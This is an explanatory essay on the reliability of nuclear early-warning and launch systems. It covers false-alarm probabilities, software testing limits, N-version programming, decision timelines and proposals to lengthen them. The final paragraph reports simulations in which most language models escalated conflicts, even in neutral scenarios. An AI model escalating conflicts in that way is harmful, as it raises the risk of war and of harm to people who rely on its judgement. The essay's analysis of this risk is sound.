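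Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, though nobody knows the real figure. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, as planners once expected of the Greenland radars, and gives one false alarm per decade. NORAD's false alarms were more frequent than that, with at least three in the seven months up to June 1980.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. One false alarm per decade is about 0.000274 per day, so:

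```
P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.000274)
                  ≈ 0.0036
```

The result is about 0.4%. In 100 million days, or about 274,000 years, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 27,400 false alarms, so only 99 of some 27,500 alarms would be real.

For 99% of alarms to be real, the system could give only one false alarm every 274,000 years. A government that accepted 90% would still need false alarms to be rarer than one every 25,000 years. Detecting every attack would raise the chance that an alarm was real only from 0.360% to 0.364%.

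The assumed chance of an attack matters a great deal:

| Assumed chance of attack per day | Chance that an alarm is real, with one false alarm per decade | Years per false alarm needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.4% | 274,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 |
| One in 1,000 | 78% | 270 |

The last row might describe a severe crisis, but false alarms are probably more common in a crisis too, because both sides move forces and test equipment. With one false alarm per year instead of one per decade, the 78% falls to 27%. An automatic system's designers would have to assume some chance of attack, explicitly or through their choice of threshold, and no sensor can measure that chance.

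The calculation treats an alarm as a single yes or no. Officers usually know more, such as how many missiles the system reports. Bayes' rule can take such evidence into account, but raising the probability of a real attack from 0.4% to 99% would require evidence about 27,400 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm.

### More than a million years of testing

If a system fails at a constant rate *r*, the chance that it runs for a time *t* without failing is e^(−*rt*). To be 99% confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester has to run the system without failure for so long that a system with rate *r* would have only a 1% chance of passing. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 0.01 gives *t* = 4.6/*r*. For a rate of one failure in 274,000 years, the system would have to run for about 1.26 million years without failing.

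Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar figure for systems such as flight controls. These systems are usually required to have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for good statistics.

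Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a rule for an observer who knows nothing about a system beforehand. If the system runs for some period without failing, it has an even chance of running for another period of the same length. A launch system that had worked for 40 years without failing would have an even chance of lasting 40 more, and about one chance in 7,000 of lasting another 274,000 years. An observer may start with a good opinion of the system, but if the test is short compared with the reliability he wants to claim, most of his final confidence will come from that opinion.

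Fixing bugs usually makes a program more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system and found that its expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's improvement and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years.

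Butler and Finelli concede that engineers may be able to shorten the wait by testing a system much faster than real time if it rarely receives inputs. Suppose a launch system had to judge one suspicious event a month. To allow one false launch in 274,000 years, it could misjudge only one event in 3.3 million. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 15 million simulated events without an error. At a tenth of a second each, the test would take two and a half weeks.

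The 15 million events would have to be a fair sample of what the sensors will encounter, though. Somebody would have to invent most of them, and a person who had never thought of the rising moon would not include it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and said that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubts had shifted to whether one could trust the test equipment and the standard for judging the answers.

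### Two sensors and a shared cause

Engineers often build very reliable systems from several moderately reliable parts, hoping the parts will not all fail at once. Dual phenomenology applies the same idea to sensors.

Suppose the satellites and the radars each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If their errors are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm on a given day is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. That is once in 274,000 years, the rate needed for 99% confidence in the first example.

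Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both. The shared cause strikes on one day in a million:

```
independent errors:   0.000099 × 0.000099  ≈ 0.00000001 per day
shared cause:         0.01 × 0.0001        = 0.000001   per day
total:                                     ≈ 0.00000101 per day
```

The system now gives a false alarm once in about 2,700 years, a hundred times as often as before, and the shared cause accounts for 99% of the total. A third sensor would make the independent term negligible, but if the same cause affected it too, the total would hardly change. (The example counts two errors as coinciding if they fall on the same day. If they had to fall within the same few minutes, the independent term would be even smaller, and the shared cause would dominate even more.)

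The shared cause would have to produce at most one in 10,000 of each sensor's false alarms to contribute no more than the independent errors do. Testing could not establish that either, since a sensor that gives one false alarm every 27 years would take 270,000 years to give 10,000.

Common-cause failures do happen in practice. Borning mentions a 1975 cable-tray fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant that disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. Redundancy can also create new faults. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. An earlier repair had left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise properly when switched on. They failed to do so just before the first launch, which had to be postponed.

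### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running several copies gives no protection against them. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, at least two will fail in the same run only about three times in a trillion.

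In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a program that happened to be for launching missiles. It had to read up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. The specification originally came from an aerospace company.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal without discussing it with the others. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared each version's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

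Six of the individual programs never failed, and 23 gave fully correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in versions from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several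 faults with other versions.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because they had tested only one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless. They also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only one was the launch decision. Supporters of the technique replied that programs can fail independently if the teams follow best practice.

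More experiments could not settle this for a launch system. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who watched them for 100 years would probably never see two fail at once. Anyone who then assumed independence would put the chance of a system failure at about three in ten billion per hour, when it was really one in ten million. Researchers can show by experiment that programs do not fail independently, but if the system is supposed to be extremely reliable, joint failures are too rare for them to confirm independence.

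*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages from the original specification, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

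Voting still helped enough to be worthwhile for ordinary software. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But by the 4.6/*r* rule, a million tests without a failure show with 99% confidence only that a trio fails less than about 4.6 times in a million.

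### What a proof takes off the total

A proof of correctness would have caught the forgotten 180 degrees, since the specification required the programs to recognise points on a straight line. It would do nothing about a false launch that had another cause. As long as false launches are rare, their total rate is roughly the sum of the rates from each cause. The numbers in this example are invented:

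| Cause | False launches per 1,000 years, before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Coding errors | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hardware faults | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operating errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.1 |

The proof eliminates coding errors, but the average time between false launches only increases from 244 years to 323. If coding errors had caused ten false launches per 1,000 years, the same proof would have reduced the total much more, from 13.1 to 3.1. The five well-known false alarms suggest that the table's smaller share of coding errors is closer to the truth, because nobody has shown that a coding error caused any of them. But five cases are too few to estimate the proportions.

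Even assuming a failure rate of zero for proved software is optimistic, because the proof may itself contain a mistake. If it does, Littlewood and Strigini point out, the program's failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. One could in principle allow for this by estimating how often proofs are wrong, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

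Garwin's calculation about launch codes is an extreme case of reducing one term in the total risk. He put the chance of a random launch at about five in a trillion per year, which he said would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. If there is one false alarm per decade and one in a million leads to a launch, the chance of a false launch is one in ten million per year, about 19,000 times as high as the chance of a random launch.

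Garwin's plan would also have given up radar confirmation, which would have increased a much larger part of the risk. In the earlier example with two sensors, relying on the satellites alone would increase false alarms from one in 2,700 years to one in 27 years, and no improvement to the codes could make up for that.

### Software that may be perfect

Proofs have an advantage over tests because they give evidence that a program will never fail, rather than evidence about how often it fails. An assessor who has good reason to be 99.9% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 99.9% sure that it will run for 274,000 years without failing, and he doesn't have to test it for that long.

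In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use this idea to get around the problem of independence. They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is ordinary complex software, which presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may plausibly be perfect.

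Suppose that A fails once in every 10,000 occasions on which it has to act, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B would fail every time A does. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most

```
(chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)
     = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million
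```

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues confirm in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this product is a safe upper limit. The limit holds because whether B is perfect does not vary from one input to the next. One can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two imperfect programs, because both may be prone to failing on the same inputs.

The two numbers still have to be estimated, and an assessor's doubts about A and B may be linked, for example because both rest on the same understanding of the problem. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three quantities are enough to set a cautious limit. A figure of one in 10 million has been required of a real system, the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They also note that a later British reactor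 design called for one in a billion.

Just as the safe state for a reactor is to shut down, the safe state for preventing a false launch is to keep the missiles in their silos, so channel B would be a simple program that can veto a launch. The toy launch rule is simple enough, but "perfect" in this calculation has to mean that B never permits a launch when there is no attack. The toy rule only satisfies its specification, and it would not have vetoed a launch triggered by the training tape. Its chance of being imperfect in this sense is therefore 100%, and the system is no safer than channel A alone.

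The method works better when engineers can state the requirement completely in terms of the program's inputs. A program that blocks every launch order without a valid code could plausibly be perfect. It would prevent unauthorized launches, but not a launch ordered by a president who believes a false alarm.

### Could anyone trust missile-defence software?

The problem of testing also arose in the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing and argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software.

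Borning reports that a study for the Defense Department estimated the system would need six to ten million lines of code. It would have to start attacking enemy missiles within about 90 seconds of launch, which would leave almost no role for people. Engineers could test parts of it and run simulations, but they couldn't test the whole system under realistic conditions without fighting a nuclear war. They would also have to keep changing the software as the Soviet Union changed its weapons.

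The defenders' best technical reply came from the panel Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. It agreed that software was the project's most serious problem, but blamed designs that required tight coordination. It recommended a decentralised system in which each battle station could work largely on its own. Engineers could then hope to understand and test one station without testing them all.

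Borning objected that a station working alone would need to do everything the whole system did, so it would be just as hard to test. The stations would also have to exchange data to track warheads and tell them from decoys. Even if they exchanged nothing, one station's weapons could disturb another's sensors, for instance when a warhead blew up. The Eastport design might well have made the software easier to write, but it did not provide the realistic test that would justify trusting the software.

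An imperfect missile defence can still be useful. If it stopped half the warheads, it might save many lives, provided that no government relied on it to stop them all. Parnas's conclusion is therefore stronger against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" than against a more modest shield. An automatic launch system, by contrast, would have to avoid false launches entirely, because even one could start a nuclear war.

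Firing interceptors by mistake would be less serious than firing nuclear missiles, but Borning feared that it could set off alerts on both sides. The programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning made the same objection to this as to a launch-on-warning policy activated only in a crisis.

### The yearly risk of an accidental war

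The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from history about the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no accidental nuclear war has happened in those 77 years. By the 4.6/*r* rule, this record shows with 99% confidence only that the risk has averaged less than about 6% per year. The record fits a risk of 1% per year or one in a million per year almost equally well.

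A more detailed estimate multiplies the yearly number of false alarms by the chance that a given false alarm leads to a launch, which is harder to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of the chance of success. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For five false alarms that people caught, this gives a 6 in 7 chance of catching the next one and a 1 in 7 chance that it leads to a launch. At one false alarm per decade, the chance of a false launch would be about 1.4% per year.

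Few people who knew the procedures would accept 1 in 7. Investigators of the American alarms thought the country had been far from launching its missiles. An analyst can account for that by starting with a lower probability, but the estimate will then largely reflect the analyst's opinion of the procedures. Counting minor alerts as well doesn't help much. With 500 harmless alerts in 50 years, the formula gives a 1 in 502 chance of a launch per alert, but at ten alerts a year, the yearly risk is about 2%.

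An average over many years also mixes quiet periods with crises. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment can't be used to predict its reliability in another, and nearly all the evidence about warning systems comes from peacetime. In 1987 Borning was more worried about several things going wrong together than about an isolated computer or operator error, which he thought was probably not one of the main ways a nuclear war might start. One such combination would be a computer failure during an international crisis in which each side's alerts were already provoking the other's. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the failure and the crisis as if they were independent would make this combination look much too unlikely.

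## How many minutes are there to decide, and can the time be lengthened?

An American president would probably have six to twelve minutes to decide how to respond to missiles from Russia, and perhaps none if they came from a submarine near the coast. A government could gain hours or even days by giving up launch on warning, but it would then need weapons, leaders and communications that could survive an attack. Weapons on submarines would probably survive, but communications might not.

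### A missile from another continent

The most detailed public timeline comes from Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer who warned Congress in the 1980s about launch on warning. He published it in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) and revised it slightly in *Loose cannons* (2020). He reconstructed the timeline himself, and the times for the human steps are estimates. The last column of the table applies those times to a submarine missile and assumes that the president decides as soon as the briefing ends.

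| Step | Time needed | Intercontinental missile: minutes since launch | Submarine missile: minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams assess the processed data | 3 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | up to 5 minutes | 9 | 9 |
| Officers brief the president | 1 minute | 10 | 10 |
| Radars confirm the attack | alongside other steps | 10–15 | no estimate |
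| President decides | whatever remains | 17 | 10 |
| Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | 3 minutes | 20 | 13 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 minutes | 22 | 15 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 5 minutes | 27 | 20 |
| Enemy warheads explode | | 27–30 | 10–15 |

If the warning teams have medium or high confidence in the threat, officers try to connect the president with about a dozen senior officials and commanders. Even in exercises, some fail to join the call in time, and the others speak only if the president asks for their views. The briefing covers the threat, the options and the likely number of deaths in Russia. Blair said in BloombergQuint's interview *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017) that the briefing might last no longer than half a minute.

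The launch order is about half the length of a tweet, so it is quick to send. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the successor to SAC, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

The steps before the president's decision take ten minutes, and the steps after it take another ten. That leaves seven minutes to decide if the first warheads arrive 27 minutes after launch, or ten if they arrive after 30. The radars report during this time, so a president who waits for them to confirm the attack, as dual phenomenology requires, may have only two minutes left.

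The flight time of about 30 minutes is the firmest of these numbers. Borning says it is similar in the other direction, so Russian leaders are under the same pressure. Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair usually said about six minutes, as Ronald Reagan did, but The Japan Times (2017) cites Blair for "at most 10". The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, says less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, says at most twelve. Some of the difference may come from assumptions about how long the launch takes. Falcone and colleagues give a minimum of five minutes for the launch sequence, half the ten minutes Blair allows between the decision and the last missile's departure.

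### Submarines and neighbours

A ballistic missile from a submarine off the American coast would take 10 to 15 minutes to reach Washington. Even if the president decided the moment the briefing ended, the first American missiles would leave their silos at minute 15 and the last at minute 20. By then, warheads could have destroyed Washington. A missile from the Atlantic would take longer to reach the silos in Montana, but the crews there can't use the extra minutes without an order. Skipping the conference would save up to five minutes, but the president would have to decide without advice.

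Stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines might give no warning, which would make launch on warning useless against them. Blair expected them to reach the East Coast undetected, so that the first sign of an attack could be the explosion that killed the leadership.

Soviet leaders had a similar problem in the 1980s. The Pershing II needed 12 minutes or less to reach its targets, though experts disagreed about whether it could reach the command centres around Moscow. American submarines had been able to strike the Soviet Union from the Arctic Ocean since the 1960s, but their missiles were much less accurate.

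India and Pakistan have even less time. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart. If one ignores the air and the curvature of the Earth, the trajectory that needs the least launch speed starts at 45 degrees, and a missile on it covers a distance *R* in a time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

```
t = √(2R/g) = √(2 × 700,000 m / 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 378 seconds
```

The calculated flight time is a little over six minutes. This leaves out the engine's burn time, so the real flight might last seven or eight.

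If detection and assessment took four minutes, as in Blair's timeline, three or four minutes would remain for everything else. Blair says in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that India's prime minister has a nuclear "suitcase" with dedicated satellite channels. That would help him send an order quickly, but it would not lengthen a missile's flight. Between such close neighbours, launch on warning would hardly be practical unless somebody had settled the response in advance or a machine made the decision.

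### What goes when time runs short

Short flight times are the main reason given for automating the launch decision. A computer doesn't need a conference, a briefing or time to deliberate, which take up to 13 minutes in Blair's timeline. But it can't make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. To respond to a submarine-launched missile in time, it might have to act on the first evidence it received. People could have used most of the time it saved to check that evidence.

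The American procedure allows three minutes for the initial assessment. According to Blair, the warning crews in the two most frightening false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the alarm and lost their jobs for it. Planners could save time by not waiting for the radars, but this would cause far more false alarms.

Even without automation, people have little to do except follow a script. Blair and his crewmate had practised so often that they could launch scores of missiles within one or two minutes of receiving the order. President George W. Bush complained that he couldn't get off the "crapper" in time to authorise a launch.

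### One side's precaution is the other side's warning

A government with only minutes to decide can't wait to find out why the other side is preparing its forces, so it has to prepare its own. The other side then has the same problem. Borning therefore treated the American and Soviet forces as a single interacting system. His precedent was the summer of 1914, when mobilisation by some European powers led others to mobilise.

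The chip failure of June 1980 could have started such a sequence. Bomber crews started their engines, a command aircraft took off in Hawaii, missile crews went to a higher state of alert and submarines received a notice. The Soviet Union may well have observed some of this, but according to the Pentagon it did not visibly respond.

A simple model shows why the same mistake might have turned out differently in a crisis. Suppose that each side answers any rise in the other's readiness with a rise *k* times as large. If a false alarm raises one side's readiness by one unit, the rises on both sides add up to

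```
1 + k + k² + k³ + …  =  1/(1 − k)     for k below 1
```

With *k* at 0.2, the total is 1.25 and the alarm soon dies out. With *k* at 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the alerts keep growing until somebody breaks the pattern or fires. Nobody can measure *k*, but it was evidently close to zero in June 1980. It would be higher in a crisis, when both sides expect the worst, and short decision times raise it further. Nobody has been able to test the two command systems while both were on high alert.

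The two sides came closer to that during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. A group of American officials feared that the Soviet Union would send troops to fight Israel, and ordered a worldwide alert while President Nixon slept. Blair was on duty in Montana that night. He took out his launch keys and codes, strapped himself into his chair and waited for an order to fire. He later wrote that Soviet forces were also going on high alert.

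Deployments can interact in the same way, but more slowly. NATO reduced Soviet decision time by basing the Pershing II in Europe. Defence Minister Ustinov then announced that the Soviet Union had put more nuclear-armed submarines off the American coasts, which reduced American decision time.

### Better use of the minutes, and slower weapons

The least controversial proposal is to waste less of the available time. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, recommends giving decision-makers a clear visual picture of the situation in addition to a voice conference. This might save a minute of explanation, though it wouldn't change when the warheads arrive.

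Smith suggested using treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down, without saying how. One way is to keep missiles far from their targets. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, agreeing to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing II. The treaty ended in 2019.

It never covered missiles on submarines, and a treaty that kept submarines away from foreign coasts would be very hard to verify. To confirm that no submarine is within ten minutes' missile flight of Washington, somebody has to know where the submarines are. But a submarine is safe from attack only as long as the enemy can't find it, and safe submarines allow a government to wait before launching.

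Some newer missiles can change direction in flight, so warning teams can't predict where they will land. Blair reports that officers alerted Presidents Bush and Obama to such ambiguous launches several times as they happened, which he says never occurred during the Cold War.

### Waiting until the attack is over

A government can gain much more time by planning to ride out an attack, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Blair wanted the president to spend the minutes after a warning leaving Washington.

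In the 1980s he had proposed a stricter rule, "no immediate second use". As Borning describes it, nobody would have had the authority to conduct offensive operations until 24 hours after a Soviet attack, which is about 200 times the seven minutes in the timeline. A false alarm would have become obvious long before then, because no weapons would have exploded.

The standard objection is that the silo missiles might be destroyed by then. Von Hippel replies that the United States has 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, and that if these don't deter an attack, launching the silo missiles on warning won't make the difference. Every American warhead has an assigned target, and he thinks the Pentagon insists on the option because Strategic Command cares more about covering all the targets than about avoiding a mistaken launch. This is a critic's interpretation of the military's motives, but his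 argument about the submarines doesn't depend on it.

A more serious objection is that an attack could destroy the command system, and Blair himself made this objection at length. He thought a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have cut the Cold War leadership off from its forces. The best hope of getting an order out was "Looking Glass", an aircraft that was always in the air with a general on board. But studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would destroy its electronics and leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Its three-mile trailing antenna also tended to jam. Engineers have since protected the electronics. In 2020, Blair still expected the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, although the submarines could last for days or even months.

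If he was right, a 24-hour delay would be risky today. An order given after 24 hours would be useless if the network had failed after two hours, and an enemy who knew this might hope to escape retaliation. Leaders who feared losing control would also be tempted to fire early. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that riding out an attack was official policy but that the military had never accepted it "at the operational level".

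Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority, which relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning but spread launch codes throughout the military. A missile crew couldn't have told whether an order really had the president's approval. Bill Clinton quietly ended the arrangement around 1993. Blair wanted to rebuild the command system instead, with large numbers of small, cheap satellites and command posts on land and at sea that would survive as long as the submarines. He thought this would raise annual spending on the system from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more.

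In Winnefeld's proposal, "Decide under attack", the president orders a delayed strike that he or she can later cancel. This avoids the problem because the order is sent while communications still work. The president could, for example, prepare submarines and land-based missiles for the strike but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. As with Garwin's disarming command, the danger is that the cancellation doesn't get through.

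Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake a warning on several systems, provoke an order and then disrupt communications. They answer that other channels would still work, since no real attack would have damaged them. That is probably true of an accidental false alarm, but an enemy who could fake warnings on several systems might also have prepared to disrupt the other channels. The delay also does not protect missiles in silos, which would still be in place when the warheads arrived.

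### Missiles that can't be fired at once

Another option is to make a quick launch physically impossible. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (2018), Blair, Jessica Sleight and Emma Claire Foley recommend taking weapons off alert by moving them into monitored storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Even a president who believed a false alarm could not then launch them within minutes.

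Critics of such plans fear a race to put the weapons back on alert. Suppose that one country needs 24 hours to return its missiles to alert and its rival needs 36. If both start at the same time, there will be 12 hours when only the first country has missiles ready, and it may be tempted to use them. The rival therefore has a reason to start early, perhaps at the first sign of trouble. Putting warheads back on missiles looks like preparing for war, so one country's alert could again trigger the other's, though more slowly.

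The danger of the race would depend on what the faster country could gain. A 12-hour head start would gain it little if its rival still had submarines at sea ready to retaliate. Monitoring would also give each side hours of notice instead of minutes. The objection is much stronger if a plan takes every submarine off alert or if a country has few submarines.

As a candidate in 2007, Barack Obama complained that American nuclear policy still focused on deterring the Soviet Union, "a country that doesn't exist". In 2013 he directed the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep the option available. According to Blair, that guidance was still in force in 2020.

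### Doing without silos

Blair and his co-authors would also have abolished the 400 American silo missiles. Their plan had five new submarines, three of them normally at sea with a total of 384 warheads. They named 445 targets, such as leadership facilities, oil refineries and power plants, and assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could deal with 30% of them, leaving about 312 for the 384 warheads.

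The list contained no enemy nuclear forces, which affects the timing as much as the numbers. A government that wants to destroy missiles in their silos has to hit them before they are launched, but it can still strike a refinery the next day.

With only three submarines at sea, a breakthrough in submarine detection or a shared defect in their reactors could disable most of the force. Blair and colleagues therefore kept 40 bombers in reserve, with their warheads in storage. These would help if the submarine problem were discovered in time to arm the bombers. They would be less useful in a surprise attack because, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* notes, the bomber fleet is acutely vulnerable in its normal peacetime state.

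Giving up silo-based missiles would also leave one of the two reasons for haste in place. The president would no longer have to launch missiles before they were destroyed in their silos, but might still fear being killed or cut off before giving any order. Blair and colleagues therefore made the command system their top priority for modernisation.

Von Hippel has a more tactical argument for scrapping the silo missiles. He says decades of attempts to persuade the Pentagon to change its priorities have failed, but Congress sometimes cancels programmes that run far over budget and behind schedule, as the Minuteman replacement project now does.

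### The debate over deterrence since 2025

Defenders of launch on warning doubt that deterrence would work as well without it. Blair describes a 2019 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses that found an advantage even in the danger of a rash decision, because Russia could be less confident of managing the escalation after a first strike if a hurried president might order a huge response. The argument has some force, since an attacker does have to consider that possibility. But the president would also be hurried after a false alarm, when there is no attacker to deter.

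The Council on Foreign Relations reports another argument for keeping the option, that US forces can survive an attack and that nothing requires the president to launch. Both statements are true, but the first weakens the case for the option, since a country whose forces can survive has less need to fire before an attack arrives. The second is harder to assess, because a president who is free to wait may still be under great pressure to launch. Butler said the military had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

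Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, in which a single missile heads for Chicago, brought the subject to a wider public in October 2025. Heller (2025), in *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*, used the film's release to draw attention to the short decision time. American policy has not changed since then, and Gebara was still recommending the land-based missiles to Congress in April 2026.

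The film's plot is an easy case for waiting. One warhead on Chicago would be a catastrophe, but it could not destroy the silos, the submarines or the command system, so the president could wait to find out who had fired it and why without losing any ability to retaliate.

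## What does human judgement add, and when does it fail?

People can use knowledge that the sensors don't provide, and they can decide that the equipment is wrong. Both abilities helped them reject the false alarms on record. But in experiments, people often obey a computer even when accurate instruments in front of them contradict it. Military crews have also shot down airliners and allied aircraft even though a person had final authority over each shot.

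### Knowledge that was not on the screen

The toy launch rule fires when satellites and radars each report at least N missiles, and it uses no other information. Human judgement can also draw on facts that no sensor supplies. The officers who discussed the alarm from Thule knew where Khrushchev was, and Petrov knew that five missiles would make a strange first strike.

The officers could also blame the instrument. The rule treats a count of 200 as 200 missiles, but an officer can treat it as something the equipment has produced and ask what might have caused it. (A program can do this to a limited extent. The parity check that would have caught NORAD's faulty chip rejects a message as damaged, but only if the damage is of a kind that the designers anticipated.)

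It is hard to doubt equipment that was built to get attention. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the siren and the large red screen that flashed "launch" at Petrov, while the system rated its report at the highest level of confidence. Petrov said later that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He still reported a malfunction, so his superiors heard a more confident judgement than he had reached.

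### Could a programmer have written it down?

A programmer could include any one of these facts in a specification, for example as a probability. In the earlier calculation, with a one in a million chance of attack per day and one false alarm per decade, an alarm had a 0.4% chance of being real. Suppose that an attack is ten times less likely while the enemy's leader is visiting the target country, and that a newly opened radar station gives a false alarm every month:

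```
P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0000001) / (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.033)
                  ≈ 0.000003
```

The chance falls to about three in a million. A program using these numbers would have discounted the Thule report as heavily as the officers did.

Software could have taken the leader's travels into account only if a programmer had decided in advance that they mattered. The officers at Thule didn't need a rule about state visits, because they could see that this one was relevant when the alarm came. Interpreting the next alarm might depend on knowing about a public holiday or a letter from Norway, and the programmer would have to anticipate that too.

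Written rules also give an enemy something to exploit. If a launch system requires stronger evidence of an attack whenever the enemy's leader is abroad, an enemy who learns of the rule has a reason to attack while its leader is away. A person can be deceived in the same way, but the enemy can't be as sure beforehand that the deception will work.

### Reliable people and correct acts

Smith observed that people usually describe an act in a particular situation, rather than a person, as correct or incorrect. A person can be reliable, meaning they have the experience and judgement to act correctly in most situations, including some that nobody prepared them for.

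His example is a soldier leaving for war, whose family tells him to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and above all bring honour to his country. These instructions can't cover everything, and nobody expects the soldier to follow them blindly. If he kills women and children on a commander's orders, a court martial can convict him. Armies therefore demand obedience but hold soldiers responsible for noticing when an order no longer fits the situation or is plainly wrong.

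Nobody can test a launch system in real use, so Smith also considered the suggestion that engineers build responsibility into the machine instead. He pointed out that people can be responsible without knowing what responsibility consists of, so they have no description of it to give a programmer, though he did not claim that the task was impossible in principle. Even a responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do.

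Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, takes a more favourable view of human fallibility in *Salvific User Error*, an article in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*. According to the Russian news outlet RTVI, he argues that doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that people have prevented nuclear war by departing from their instructions. He would use AI to analyse intelligence but not to decide whether to launch. He cites simulations in which most of the language models tested escalated conflicts, even in neutral scenarios.

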